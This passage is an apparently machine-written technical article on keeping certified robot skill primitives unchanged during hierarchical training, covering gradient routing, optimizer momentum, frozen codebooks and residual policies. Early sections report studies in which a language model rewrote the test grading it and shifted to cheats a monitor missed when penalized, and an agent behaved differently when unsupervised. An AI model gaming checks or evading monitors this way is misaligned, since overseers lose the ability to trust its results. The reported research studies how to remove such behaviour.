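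One of their experiments used a policy much like the soft mixture in the two-speed example. A gating network weighted the outputs of two experts in a small grid world containing a diamond and a ghost. The supervisor wanted the agent to reach the diamond, but could see which square the agent reached in only some episodes. In those episodes, the masks limited the update to the diamond expert or the ghost expert, depending on where the agent ended up. In the rest, both experts trained normally.

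After training, Cloud and colleagues steered the agent using only the diamond expert. At a labeling rate of 5%, it performed about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. An agent that was instead penalized for reaching the ghost under supervision learned to avoid it when supervised and to seek nearby ghosts when unsupervised. Cloud and colleagues describe the setting as simplistic. The method also works only if the policy still behaves coherently after part of it is switched off.

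They placed their masks on activations, the values passed between layers, so the weights that come after a mask can still receive gradients. Suppose a hidden unit computes h = w1·s and the next layer outputs w2·h, with s = 1, w1 = 1 and w2 = 2. If the error at the output is −2, the gradients are −4 for w1 and −2 for w2. Detaching h removes the gradient for w1 but not for w2, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 still moves w2 to 2.2. Anything before w1 also loses the gradient that would have come through h.

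Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, identified both problems in language models. To fix them, they compute every gradient normally and then set the gradients of the protected weights to zero before the optimizer uses them, which leaves the other gradients unchanged. They used this method to confine biology to a small part of a model trained on Wikipedia, and then deleted that part. The loss of general knowledge was equivalent to about 5% of the training compute. The older method did about as well as a model trained without the biology articles had done after a fifth of its training. It also masked fewer layers, so the placement of the masks explains only part of the difference. A version of the new method that left the output layers (w2 in the example) unmasked also separated biology from other knowledge less well.

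Routing depends on labels, and some examples will lack them. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues routed Spanish text to a small part of a bilingual model but left a fifth of it unlabelled. After they deleted that part, the remaining weights had learned about as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. Cloud and colleagues had predicted such an effect, which they call "absorption". In their account, once one part of a network handles a subject, it reduces the error on related examples, so other parts learn less about that subject.

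*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) later extended routing to larger language models, of up to 5 billion parameters, with separate modules for subjects such as virology. Deleting a module reduced knowledge of its subject nearly as much as leaving that subject out of training. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not used the method in its production models.

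Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to reinforcement learning, where a model may earn reward by cheating. They added two adapters, small sets of extra neurons, to a frozen language model with 8 billion parameters. The model solved arithmetic puzzles but could rewrite the test that graded its answers. A monitor detected one form of cheating and missed others. Flagged attempts updated only one of the adapters, which could be removed, while all other attempts updated both.

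Before the removal, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated, and in a version where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the original model. When flagged attempts were penalized instead, the model switched to a cheat that the monitor could not detect, in about 26% of attempts. With the same adapters but no routing, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the removal.

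Optimizers such as Adam can partly undo such masks because they divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If masking half of the examples makes an adapter's gradient half as large, Adam soon compensates by taking steps twice as large relative to that gradient. Ward and colleagues therefore calculated the running estimate from the unmasked gradient. They also trained the model on separate coding problems with the removable adapter switched off, because the main training never directly optimizes the model as it will be once that adapter is removed.

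For a skill library, an engineer could apply updates from task episodes to a removable adapter and let only approved retraining episodes change a primitive. The primitive's certificate would then apply only with the adapter removed, but the planner would have learned with the adapter in place. None of these experiments started with a tested skill and checked whether its limit still held.

The guarantee also depends on how the program chooses the mask. If the mask blocks gradients to the primitives in every task episode, it protects their weights as fully as sg(θ). If a classifier decides which episodes to block, a single mistake can break the guarantee, as in the original example, where one unblocked update took the fast primitive past its certified limit. A 0.7% leak may be acceptable when the aim is to remove most of a model's Spanish, but not when a primitive must never exceed a speed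 limit.

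## Separate optimizers and alternating updates

A stop-gradient removes a derivative during the backward pass. An engineer can instead give the planner and the primitives separate optimizers, the parts of a training program that turn gradients into weight changes. Each optimizer changes only the weights on its own list, so a derivative can reach a primitive's weights without changing them. The loss determines what the weights learn, so if both optimizers minimize the task loss, the primitives still learn the task.

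### Stored gradients

PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks, splits an update into three calls, listed in order in PyTorch's *torch.optim* (2025). `zero_grad()` clears old gradients, `backward()` computes new ones and stores them with the weights, and `step()` changes the weights. `zero_grad()` and `step()` belong to an optimizer and affect only the weights on its list, but by default `backward()` adds a gradient to the one stored for every trainable weight that contributed to the loss.

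With a planner-only optimizer, the primitives' stored gradients do no harm because nothing applies them. But suppose the designer also trains the primitives on a loss of their own:

```
for batch in data:
    planner_opt.zero_grad()
    skill_opt.zero_grad()
    task_loss(batch).backward()     # stores gradients for planner and skills
    planner_opt.step()              # changes only the planner
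    skill_loss(batch).backward()    # adds to the skills' stored gradients
    skill_opt.step()                # applies both gradients to the skills
```

The error in this loop is easy to miss because the loop clears every gradient once per batch. In the two-speed example, a skill loss of ½(θ2 − 2)² would hold the fast primitive at its certified speed. At θ2 = 2 the gradient of this loss is zero, so θ2 should not change. But the task loss has already stored a gradient of −2, and the last line moves θ2 to 2.2. If the program ran ten planner updates before each skill update without clearing the skills' gradients, the stored gradient would be −20, and a single step would move θ2 to 4.

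The correction is to clear the skills' gradients after the task loss has used them:

```
for batch in data:
    planner_opt.zero_grad()
    task_loss(batch).backward()
    planner_opt.step()
    skill_opt.zero_grad()           # discards the task gradient
    skill_loss(batch).backward()
    skill_opt.step()
```

The programmer can also write `task_loss(batch).backward(inputs=list(planner.parameters()))`, which stores gradients for the planner alone. Calling `planner_opt.zero_grad()` a second time would not help, because it clears only the planner's gradients.

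Both versions work only if each optimizer's parameter list is correct. If the programmer built the primitives as components of the planner object, `planner.parameters()` includes them, and the "planner-only" optimizer trains the whole library. The same applies to a shared encoder or a table of skill embeddings.

### Momentum and weight decay

An optimizer can also move a weight whose current gradient is zero. One cause is momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. With a momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the rule in PyTorch's *SGD* is

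b ← 0.9 · b + g

θ ← θ − 0.1 · b

where g is the current gradient and b is a running total that starts at the first gradient. If one task gradient of −2 reaches the fast primitive, b becomes −2 and θ2 moves from 2 to 2.2. Suppose the engineer then notices the leak and cuts the gradient to zero. On the next step b is −1.8, and θ2 moves to 2.38. If the gradient stays at zero, the later steps shrink by a tenth each time and θ2 approaches 4, all because of one leaked gradient.

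The other cause is weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero to discourage large values. In PyTorch's *AdamW*, a popular optimizer, the decay is "decoupled", meaning that the program applies it directly to the weight:

θ ← θ − (learning rate) · (decay) · θ

With a learning rate of 0.1, a decay of 0.01 and no gradient history, θ2 goes from 2 to 1.998. This decay compounds, so θ2 would be about 0.74 after 1,000 steps. A slower robot still stays within this speed limit. If the primitive instead computed its speed as 3 − θ, where θ is a braking weight that starts at 1, the first step would raise the speed from 2 to 2.001.

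Whether either effect occurs depends on how the gradient came to be absent. PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad* explains that an optimizer skips a weight entirely if it has no stored gradient, but carries out a normal step if the stored gradient is zero:

| Gradient stored for θ2 | Next step with momentum, from 2.2 | Next step with weight decay, from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 2 |
| Zero | 2.38 | 1.998 |

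By default, `zero_grad()` deletes the stored gradients. If a stop-gradient then keeps the loss from reaching θ2 at all, θ2 has no stored gradient and the optimizer skips it. Multiplying the gradient by a mask of 0, as in gradient routing, stores a zero instead. Hard selection with weights of (0, 1) also stores a zero, so momentum or weight decay can change the slow primitive even when the robot never runs it. Calling `zero_grad(set_to_none=False)` also leaves zeros.

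A designer who wants a single optimizer can put the primitives in a separate parameter group with its own learning rate and weight decay. Setting that group's learning rate to 0 stops both kinds of movement, but the momentum total keeps growing if task gradients still reach the primitives. With a steady gradient of −2, the total approaches −20. If the designer later restores the learning rate to 0.1 for approved retraining, the first step moves θ2 from 2 to 3.8 even if the retraining loss has a gradient of zero.

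Saving and reloading a run also preserves the momentum. PyTorch matches the saved momentum totals to weights by their position in the list, without further checks. If an engineer lists the two primitives in a different order after a restart, the slow one gets the fast one's total of −2 and moves from 1 to 1.18 even when its gradient is zero. Leaving tested primitives off every optimizer's list avoids all of these problems.

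### Option-critic: separate weights, one reward

Even a correct training loop changes the primitives if their own loss contains the task reward. Bacon, Harb and Precup designed the agent in *The Option-Critic Architecture* to learn this way. The task reward alone trains every part of the agent, including its "options", which are skills with their own rules for when to stop.

The planner does not need a differentiable choice. In their experiments it estimates the value of each skill and usually picks the highest. The skills learn from a score-function gradient:

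∇_θ J = E[ Q(s, z, a) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s, z) ]

Here Q(s, z, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s while skill z is running. It includes rewards from later in the task, even after the planner has switched to other skills. Each skill therefore learns to increase the return of the whole task, although no derivative passes from the planner to the skill.

This helps when the task changes. In a small four-room grid, the goal moved after 1,000 episodes, and the option-critic agent recovered faster than two agents without skills, averaged over 350 runs. It also outperformed DQN, a standard agent of the time, on three of four Atari games. When the agent had two skills in the submarine game Seaquest, one specialized in moving up and the other in moving down.

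The stopping rules caused more trouble. If β(s, z) is the probability that skill z stops in state s, the update for the weights ϑ of β is

ϑ ← ϑ − η · ∇_ϑ β(s, z) · (Q(s, z) − V(s))

where η is the learning rate, Q(s, z) is the value of continuing with the skill and V(s) is the value of choosing again. A skill that is worse than the alternatives becomes more likely to stop. But if the planner always chooses the best skill, V(s) is the highest of the skills' values, so the bracket is never positive and the update can only make stopping more likely. Bacon and colleagues found that skills tended to shrink over time. They expected this, because an agent that chooses a new action at every step can in theory solve any task, so long skills add nothing to the best possible return.

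Their remedy was to add 0.01 to the bracket. Suppose the current skill is worth 9.995 and the best one 10. The bracket is −0.005 without this margin. Adding the margin raises it to 0.005, so the skill continues. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) developed this into a "deliberation cost". *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) uses the same remedy and interprets the cost as how much better another skill must be before it replaces the current one. Bacon and colleagues also found that the skills' actions quickly became deterministic, and they countered this by rewarding some randomness. They attributed this problem to policy gradients in deep networks generally.

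In a tested library, a primitive's behaviour also depends on its stopping rule. A primitive that brakes safely over ten steps may be unsafe if training teaches it to end after one, even if its action weights never change.

*When Waiting is not an Option* keeps the weights of the planner, skills and stopping rules in three disjoint sets, but trains all three to increase the same expected return. Separate weights therefore don't stop the task reward from shaping the skills. Computing the skills' gradients from a different reward would prevent this, and Bacon and colleagues mention it as an alternative. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) builds on option-critic for networks that route their inputs among expert sub-networks.

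### Alternating warm-up and joint phases

Another drawback of training both levels from the start is that the skills adapt to a planner that hasn't learned anything yet. Suppose the robot must reach one of two destinations, at −1 and 1 on a line, and has two skills. If the planner picks the right skill with probability p and the loss is the squared distance from the destination, the skill meant for the right-hand destination does best by going to 2p − 1. With a random planner, p is 0.5 and both skills learn to go to the midpoint. When p is 0.9, the right-hand skill goes to 0.8.

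Frans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Meta Learning Shared Hierarchies*, used a similar example to argue for updating skills only when the planner is nearly optimal. Their method, MLSH, learns a set of skills that many related tasks share:

1. Draw a task and give the planner new random weights.
2. In the warm-up phase, train only the planner.
3. In the joint phase, train the planner and the skills on the task reward.
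4. Discard the planner and return to step 1.

During the joint phase, MLSH treats the planner's choice as part of each skill's observation and updates only the skill that was running. Frans and colleagues point out that no gradient passes between the levels, so MLSH can use a hard choice where other methods need Gumbel-softmax. The skills still receive the reward directly, as in option-critic.

In a test with two possible goal points, nine warm-up updates preceded each joint update. Without the warm-up, both skills at first moved to the same point, and one only gradually shifted to the other point. The experiments with simulated robots used 20 warm-up updates and 40 joint updates, so even this method can train the skills in most updates.

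The skills also changed during the warm-up. Frans and colleagues divided 120 processor cores into ten groups, each with its own task and planner but all sharing one set of skills. A group in its warm-up phase computed no gradients for the skills but still received those from the other groups. The researchers staggered the phases so that the skills would always receive updates. A certificate would therefore not hold throughout each warm-up in this implementation, though it would if all groups warmed up together.

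MLSH also trains the skills more slowly, with a learning rate of 0.0003 versus 0.01 for the planner. In the two-speed example, the first joint update at a rate of 0.0003 raises θ2 from 2 to 2.0006, which exceeds the limit. After about 2,300 updates, the speed would reach 3. Lower learning rates and shorter joint phases do not bound the size of the change, but they delay it, which may give an engineer time to catch it.

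Once this training ends, MLSH holds the skills fixed and trains only a planner for each new task, so an engineer could test the finished library then. In one experiment, Frans and colleagues trained a planner to get a simulated four-legged robot through an obstacle course using walking skills it had learned on simpler tasks. The planner earned a reward of 193, while a single policy trained from scratch earned none. *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning of Transferable Meta-Skills for Embodied Navigation* (2019) later used the same two phases to train navigation skills on automatically generated tasks.

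### Separate rewards for planner and skills

A designer can also reduce the share of the task reward in the skills' training. Yang, Borovikov and Zha (2020), in *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery*, trained agents for a simulated team sport. The planner received only the team's reward R, while the skills received a mixture:

R_low = α · R + (1 − α) · R_own

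R_own was high when a separate network could predict from an agent's movements which skill the agent was using. α started at 1 and decreased whenever the team's performance passed a threshold, so the skills first became useful and then more distinct.

Lowering α preserves a tested limit only if α reaches zero. Suppose the fast primitive's own loss is ½(v − 2)² and the designer mixes it with the task loss ½(v − 4)² in the same way. The primitive settles at a speed of 2 + 2α, which is 2.1 when the task loss makes up 5% of the mixture.

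Game-Guided Skill Discovery, the self-play method of Rho and colleagues, gives the skills the full game reward. It trains the two levels with separate PPO objectives, each with its own value network:

r_planner = r_game

r_skills = r_game + λ · log q(z | s)

The network q uses the robot's own state to predict which skill is running. The value of λ is between 0.005 and 0.05, depending on the game. The planner's objective also includes a bonus for using a variety of skills.

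The game reward has more influence when a win is within reach. In the ant wrestling game, λ is 0.02 and there are five skills. A skill that q identifies no better than chance receives about 0.032 less reward per step than one it always identifies correctly. With the discount factor used in training, this difference totals about 3.2 over all future steps, while winning a match gives 20. In the humanoid boxing game, a punch does damage in proportion to the square of the glove's speed, up to a cap of 12 metres per second. The game reward therefore pushes the skills towards faster punches, much as the task loss pushed θ2 upwards, and only a small penalty on joint speed counteracts this.

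In the ant games, the low-level policy receives 35 of the 91 numbers that describe the match, all about its own body and none about the opponent. Rho and colleagues wanted each skill to keep a consistent meaning whatever the opponent was doing. Limiting the inputs restricts what a skill can respond to, but the reward for beating the opponent still trains it.

Rho and colleagues ran no ablations, so they did not measure the effect of removing each reward. They argue that without the game reward the skills could be distinct but useless, and that without the distinctness reward self-play might not sort useful behaviour into separate skills. Their evidence is a comparison with three methods that discover skills without a game. A language model described a video of each skill, and the researchers measured how much the descriptions differed. Their method scored about twice as high as the best alternative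 for the ants and humanoids, and 28% higher for the robot arms. The methods differ in more than the reward, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much worse the skills would be if only the planner received the game reward.

The trained skills also behaved differently depending on what the robot had just done. When the boxing humanoid switched from its fifth skill to its second, it leaned back to evade a punch. When it switched from the second to the fifth, it threw a strong forward punch. Neither movement appeared when a skill ran alone, so testing each skill separately would have missed both.

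## Frozen primitives and frozen skill embeddings

Freezing a primitive's parameters protects it from every loss, because training no longer updates them. A stop-gradient protects it from only one loss, and a separate optimizer helps only if its own loss excludes the task reward. The engineer still has to decide which parameters to freeze, because a skill's behaviour can depend on network weights, the skill's embedding, and a learned codebook from which the program assembles skills. Freezing too few of these lets the task gradient change the skill, while freezing all of them can hurt performance on a task that needs movements missing from the library.

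### Weights, embeddings and codebooks

When several skills share one network, a table can hold their embeddings, with one row per skill. The planner outputs a row number, and the network combines the embedding in that row with the observation to produce actions. A codebook is also a table of vectors, but its entries often represent fragments of movement, in which case a skill is a sequence of entries.

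Suppose the slow and fast skills share a network with a single weight, w = 2. The table contains 0.5 for the slow skill and 1 for the fast one, and the speed is w times the entry, so the skills run at 1 and 2 as before. The planner calls the fast skill, and the task loss is again ½(v − 4)². The output error is −2, which gives

dL/dw = −2 × 1 = −2

dL/de_fast = −2 × 2 = −4

The result of one step with a learning rate of 0.1 depends on what the engineer froze:

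| Frozen | Weight | Fast entry | Slow skill's speed | Fast skill's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 3.08 |
| Weight only | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Table only | 2.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Weight and table | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With only the weight frozen, the primitive's network is still the one the engineer tested, but calling the fast skill now produces a speed of 2.8. Clipping the planner's output worked for a continuous speed setting, but it would not help here because the planner still outputs "skill 2", which is a valid choice. The change is in the embedding row that the program looks up for that skill.

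If only the table is frozen, the fast skill changes less, but the slow skill also changes, even though the planner never called it. *Goal-Oriented Skill Abstraction for Offline Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that freezes the codebook when adapting to a new task but continues to train the decoder, the network that turns codes into actions. The movement a code produces can therefore change even though the code itself stays the same.

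### How a codebook learns

Codebooks come from vector quantisation, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built into a neural network that compresses images, sound and video. In robotics, an encoder turns a short series of actions into a vector z_e, the program replaces this vector with the nearest code in the codebook, and a decoder reconstructs the actions from that code:

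k = the j with the smallest ‖z_e − e_j‖

z_q = e_k

Like a hard choice of skill, this lookup has no useful derivative. Van den Oord and colleagues used a straight-through gradient, which copies the derivative at the decoder's input to the encoder's output. *Learning Product Codebooks using Vector Quantized Autoencoders for Image Retrieval* (2018) writes this step as

z_q = z_e + sg(z_q − z_e)

The decoder receives the code, but the gradient goes only to the encoder. The codes therefore need a loss of their own, and the full training loss is

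L = L_rec + ‖sg(z_e) − e‖² + β‖z_e − sg(e)‖²

L_rec measures the reconstruction error and trains the encoder and decoder. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview, calls ‖sg(z_e) − e‖² the codebook loss. This loss treats the encoder's output as fixed and pulls the code towards it, so each code comes to summarize a cluster of similar outputs. The commitment loss, β‖z_e − sg(e)‖², treats the code as fixed and pulls the encoder's output towards it. Without this term, the outputs could keep growing faster than the codes. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 gave similar results.

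These stop-gradients don't protect the codes from a task. Suppose the codes are the two table entries, 0.5 and 1, and the decoder's weight is frozen at 2. If the encoder's output is 0.9, the nearest code is 1 and the robot moves at 2. If the designer then replaces the reconstruction loss with the task loss, the task loss's gradient of −4 bypasses the code and goes to the encoder's output. The commitment loss adds −0.05. A step with a learning rate of 0.1, applied directly to the output, would move it from 0.9 to 1.305. Meanwhile, the codebook loss would pull the code from 1 to 0.98.

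On the next step, the codebook loss pulls the code up towards the new output. The code reaches 1.045 and the robot's speed reaches 2.09, which is over the limit. If training continues, the output and the code both settle at 2, and the speed settles at 4. The task gradient changed the code only indirectly, by moving the output that the codebook loss pulls the code towards.

Removing the codes from the optimizer's list freezes them only if nothing else updates them. Van den Oord and colleagues mention an alternative in which each code is a moving average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. This averaging updates the codes without gradients, as happens with normalisation statistics, so the engineer has to switch it off separately.

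### New sequences from fixed codes

A fixed codebook prevents new codes. In the example, an encoder output of 1.3 still selects the code 1, and the decoder only ever receives 0.5 or 1. This is more restrictive than clipping, which would also allow every value between them. With one code per skill and a small codebook, an engineer could test every possible input from the planner.

Most of that advantage disappears when a skill is a sequence of codes. Xiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked with such a robot policy in *CSO*. Its planner generates the codes one at a time, and a frozen decoder turns the whole sequence into a series of continuous movements. A codebook with K codes allows Kⁿ sequences of length n. At a length of four, 2 codes give 16 sequences and 1,000 codes give a trillion.

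If the demonstrations contained only five of the 16 sequences, training on a task could lead the planner to choose any of the other 11. The decoder would turn these into movements too, although it had no examples of what those movements should look like. Testing the codes one by one would not reveal how the decoder handles these sequences, because its output depends on the combination of codes. An engineer could instead keep a list of tested sequences and block the rest, but the planner would then have fewer movements to choose from.

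Freezing also makes the codebook's inaccuracies permanent. As Xiang and colleagues explain, a code only approximates the demonstrated movement, and the errors can add up until the robot reaches situations that no demonstration covered. The planner can't make a code more precise, so it has to find other sequences of codes that succeed despite the errors.

### Tasks that the skills cover

A planner can do a lot with frozen skills if it searches them well. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020) introduced SPiRL, which many later studies use as their example of frozen skills. SPiRL compresses fixed-length action sequences into codes of ten numbers, then freezes the decoder and trains a planner to output a code.

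SPiRL also learns a skill prior, a distribution over the codes that the demonstrations contain for a given situation. A robot already holding a kettle, for instance, is more likely to need a lifting skill than a sweeping one. The prior learns alongside the skills, and a stop-gradient keeps its loss from changing the skill encoder. On a new task, the planner maximizes

J = E[ Σ r̃ − α · KL(π_ψ(z | s) ‖ p(z | s)) ]

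where r̃ is the reward collected while a skill runs, p is the prior, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the planner's distribution departs from the prior. Training adjusts α to keep this divergence near a target. The prior therefore discourages unusual codes without forbidding them.

In the block-stacking experiment, the demonstrations used five blocks and the new task used eleven. The planner stacked 3.5 blocks on average, compared with 1.5 for the best alternative. In a maze four times larger than those in the demonstrations, only SPiRL reached the goal. In a simulated kitchen, it completed a new sequence of four chores, while an agent with a prior over single actions learned only two.

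Pertsch and colleagues also trained a planner without the prior over the same kind of frozen skill space, and it rarely stacked any blocks. Poor results with frozen skills can therefore come from a planner that fails to find the right skill, even when the library contains it. None of their comparison agents fine-tuned the decoder, so these experiments do not measure how much freezing itself hurts performance.

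Their decoder does not observe the state, so a given code always produces the same sequence of actions. The planner's learning was less stable with a version that did observe it. A fixed sequence is easier to test, but the robot cannot react until the planner chooses the next code.

Fu and colleagues also made hard tasks learnable with frozen skills, which they learned from more than 20,000 household demonstrations. They trained a planner on six long tasks in a household simulator. Standard reinforcement learning from scratch never succeeded at any task, while the planner with frozen skills beat the other methods on five. On the three longest tasks, which take about 200 steps, only versions of their method had any success.

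*Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding a planner to a pretrained policy, and training only the planner for another 500,000 steps, consistently improved performance. The policy already worked without a planner, but it had evidently learned behaviour that it could not fully use on its own.

Xiang and colleagues provide the clearest figure. Their codebook and decoder stayed fixed while they improved the planner in two stages:

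1. They ran the policy, kept the successful episodes, and trained the planner and its image encoder to reproduce the skill choices in them.
2. They froze the encoder and trained the rest of the planner by reinforcement learning, treating each complete skill as one decision.

They froze the encoder because an uneven mix of successes on easy tasks and failures on hard ones gave it inconsistent gradients. Average success on LIBERO rose from 80.1% to 97.5%, above the 94.2% they list for π0. Adapting the decoder as well could have added at most 2.5 points.

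That small upper bound applies to tasks resembling the demonstrations that produced the codebook. On five tasks with a real robot arm, the method reached 61.0%, which leaves much more room for improvement. The frozen decoder may cause some of the shortfall, and the planner or its view of the scene may also contribute.

### Tasks that need different skills

Freezing does more harm when the original data was poor. Pertsch and colleagues replaced part of their block-stacking data with random movements. The average number of blocks stacked fell from 3.5 to 2.0 when half the data was random, and to 1.0 when three quarters was. The prior learned from the same data, so the decoder may not have caused the whole drop.

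*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) shows a similar dependence on data. It compares several ways of learning skills by freezing each low-level policy and training a new planner for unfamiliar maze layouts. For a simulated four-legged robot, skills from an older method, OPAL, worked well when learned from purposeful movement through mazes, but the planner failed completely when they were learned from low-quality exploration data.

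Good skills can also be wrong for a new task, and Li and colleagues warn that keeping them fixed can "considerably cap the final performance on the new task". After training planners and skills together on the apple-gathering task, they tested two simulated robots that had to jump over walls of random heights. The robots' six skills came from a world without walls. Adapting the skills along with the planner led to better learning than keeping them fixed or starting from scratch, though the paper gives only learning curves.

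Car racing puts a number on that cap. In *Skill-Critic*, Hao, Weaver and colleagues (2024) trained skills on 40,000 low-speed driving demonstrations from the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. The new task was to get through one corner as fast as possible:

| Method | Low-level policy | Finish time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Game's built-in driver | Hand-written rules | 26.1 |
| Skill-Critic | Fine-tuned skills | 27.2 |
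| Residual policy | Frozen skills plus a learned correction | 29.9 |
| SPiRL | Frozen skills | 36.4 |
| Soft actor-critic | No skills, trained from scratch | 56.8 |

The car took 9.2 seconds longer with frozen skills than with fine-tuned ones, an increase of about a third, but frozen skills were still much better than no skills. The car also hit the wall with frozen skills, because it had not learned from low-speed driving how to handle a fast approach.

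In the same study's maze experiments, the demonstrations included only movements up, down, left or right, so they lacked the diagonal and curved paths that worked better in the new mazes. SPiRL reached the goal by slow, jagged routes, while Skill-Critic learned to move diagonally and arrived significantly sooner.

Skill-Critic limits how much the skills change by penalizing their divergence from the original decoder. If both action distributions are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ, a divergence of D allows the average action to shift by

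Δ = σ · √(2D)

With σ = 0.1 and D = 2, the fast primitive's average speed could rise from 2 to 2.2. Hao and colleagues found that raising the permitted divergence improved the reward in their maze, so the extra performance came with larger changes to the skills. A very small σ kept the skills too close to the originals, while a large one let the agent forget them. The penalty controls only the average divergence, so a skill can still change a lot in a few situations.

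Evidence about frozen representations is harder to interpret. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) compares two ways of learning the representation of subgoals, the targets that a planner passes to a low-level policy. Training it jointly with the rest of the system gave higher success rates on four mazes than training it beforehand:

| Maze | Trained jointly | Trained beforehand |
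|---|---|---|
| Medium | 84.4% | 75.0% |
| Large | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| Giant | 64.5% | 48.5% |
| Teleport | 31.4% | 18.0% |

The paper's table labels the second version "frozen", but according to the text, the low-level policy's gradients continued to fine-tune it. The difference may therefore come from sharing the representation with the value function, which happened only in joint training. Results also varied widely between runs, with a spread of about 15 points for joint training on the two hardest mazes. The comparison favours joint training but doesn't isolate the effect of freezing.

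### Residual policies and the return of full control

Many designers keep the frozen skills and add a small network that corrects their actions. Rana and colleagues, whose planner searches a frozen skill space, call this network a residual policy. At every step, it observes the robot's state, the chosen code z and the action a′ that the frozen decoder proposes. It then outputs a correction δ, and the robot carries out the sum:

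a = a′ + δ

They learned their skills from simple scripted controllers that pushed and grasped a block on an empty table. Each new task required something different:

- pushing a block across a more slippery table;
- placing a block in a tray, whose rim was an obstacle;
- stacking a small block on a larger one, although the scripts could not lift the gripper that high;
- using a hook to move unfamiliar objects over a bumpy surface.

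With the residual policy, the robot achieved the highest final performance on all four tasks. An otherwise identical version without it learned less well, because the planner could only rearrange existing movements. Rana and colleagues phased in the correction over the first 20,000 steps so that its initially random output would not distort the skills while the planner learned to use them.

The residual policy helps because it gives the agent "full control over the MDP", meaning that the agent can again choose any action at any step. If the frozen skill proposes a′, the residual policy can output a* − a′ to make the robot carry out any action a*. The skills still make learning faster, since the agent starts from sensible movements, but they no longer limit what it can eventually learn to do.

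In the two-speed example, suppose the engineer freezes the fast primitive at 2 and adds a correction δ that starts at 0. The speed is 2 + δ, and the gradient for δ is initially −2. One step moves δ to 0.2 and the speed to 2.2, and after n steps the speed is 4 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ. Training the primitive's own weight produced the same speeds. The primitive is unchanged, but the robot still exceeds the limit just as it would if nothing had been frozen.

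A planner can sometimes regain the same control without a residual policy. Li and colleagues point to earlier methods in which each skill is an invertible function, so every action corresponds to some input. A new layer on top can then completely overwrite the frozen skill. The primitive v = 2z is invertible, and setting z = 2 produces a speed of 4. Restricting z to its tested range removes this freedom, but a residual policy bypasses the primitive's input and needs a separate limit.

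The cube-arranging system of Mattes and colleagues rescales the frozen skill's outputs as well as adding a correction. If the multiplier is 0, the skill's output disappears and the system's second policy commands that part of the robot directly. With a multiplier of 0 and an offset of 4, the example robot would move at 4 whatever the fast primitive did.

Mattes and colleagues' results also show that freezing can improve performance. When they fine-tuned the single-cube skill on scenes with many cubes, using the same amount of training, it failed even with numbers of cubes it had trained on. The frozen skill, with its inputs and outputs edited, handled larger scenes. They attribute this partly to the skill's existing ability to place one cube, which freezing preserved, so only the corrections had to be learned.

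Residual policies do not always recover the performance lost by freezing. In the racing experiment, the residual version saved 6.5 of the 9.2 seconds, but its steering oscillated. In the mazes, it eventually stopped reaching the goal. Hao and colleagues suspect that the reward was too distant to guide a correction learned independently of the planner. Skill-Critic instead used the planner's longer-term value estimates to train the low-level policy.

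An engineer can restrict the correction like any other input or output. *ReinforceGen* (2025) describes a robot system that subtracts a penalty of α‖δ‖² from the reward for completing a skill. Like the penalty on an out-of-range skill parameter, this does not fully restore a limit. In the two-speed example, the robot still settles at about 2.1 with α = 10.

A hard bound is more reliable. If the program clips δ to between −0.1 and 0.1, the speed can't exceed 2.1, and an engineer who wants to keep the limit at 2 can certify the primitive for 1.9 instead. Or the program can clip the final speed to 2 after adding the correction. Neither method protects the timing of a movement, because several small corrections could each stay within the bound but together make the robot brake too late. A tight bound also restricts what the correction can achieve. A small correction may be enough to compensate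 for a slightly slippery table, but in the racing task the skills had to change from slow to fast driving, so it would probably have recovered little of the lost time.

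## What blocking gradients costs in vision-language-action models

The largest experiments on blocking gradients involve vision-language-action models. They measure how a robot's performance changes when one part of its network stops learning from another part's errors. The stop-gradient in these models protects the backbone from the action expert's gradients, which is the reverse of protecting a tested skill from the gradients of a planner's task. The robots contain no tested skills, and none of the experiments checks whether a safety limit still held after training.

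Training is "coupled" if the action expert's loss can update the backbone and "insulated" if a stop-gradient prevents this. Researchers disagree about which works better, partly because the result depends on what else the backbone learns from.

### Action tokens as a substitute signal

In coupled training, the expert's gradient can train the backbone to produce the features robot control requires. An insulated backbone has to learn them from another source, usually action tokens. FAST, the most common method, converts a short series of movements into discrete tokens by expressing the movements as a sum of slow and fast oscillations, rounding the coefficients and compressing the result. The backbone learns to predict these tokens as it would predict words. The action expert has no access to them, and the robot does not need to generate them when it acts, so they serve only to shape the backbone's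 features.

A small example shows how the two signals can replace each other. Let d be 1 when the road ahead is clear and −1 when something blocks it, and suppose that the correct change in speed is also d. The backbone computes a feature h = w·d, but pretraining has left w at 0, so the feature ignores obstacles. The action expert outputs θh, with θ = 1. A second output, uh with u = 1, stands in for the token predictor. The loss for each output is half its squared error, so the gradients for w are

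from the expert: (θh − d) · θ · d = −1

from the token predictor: (uh − d) · u · d = −1

The total gradient for w depends on which signals reach it:

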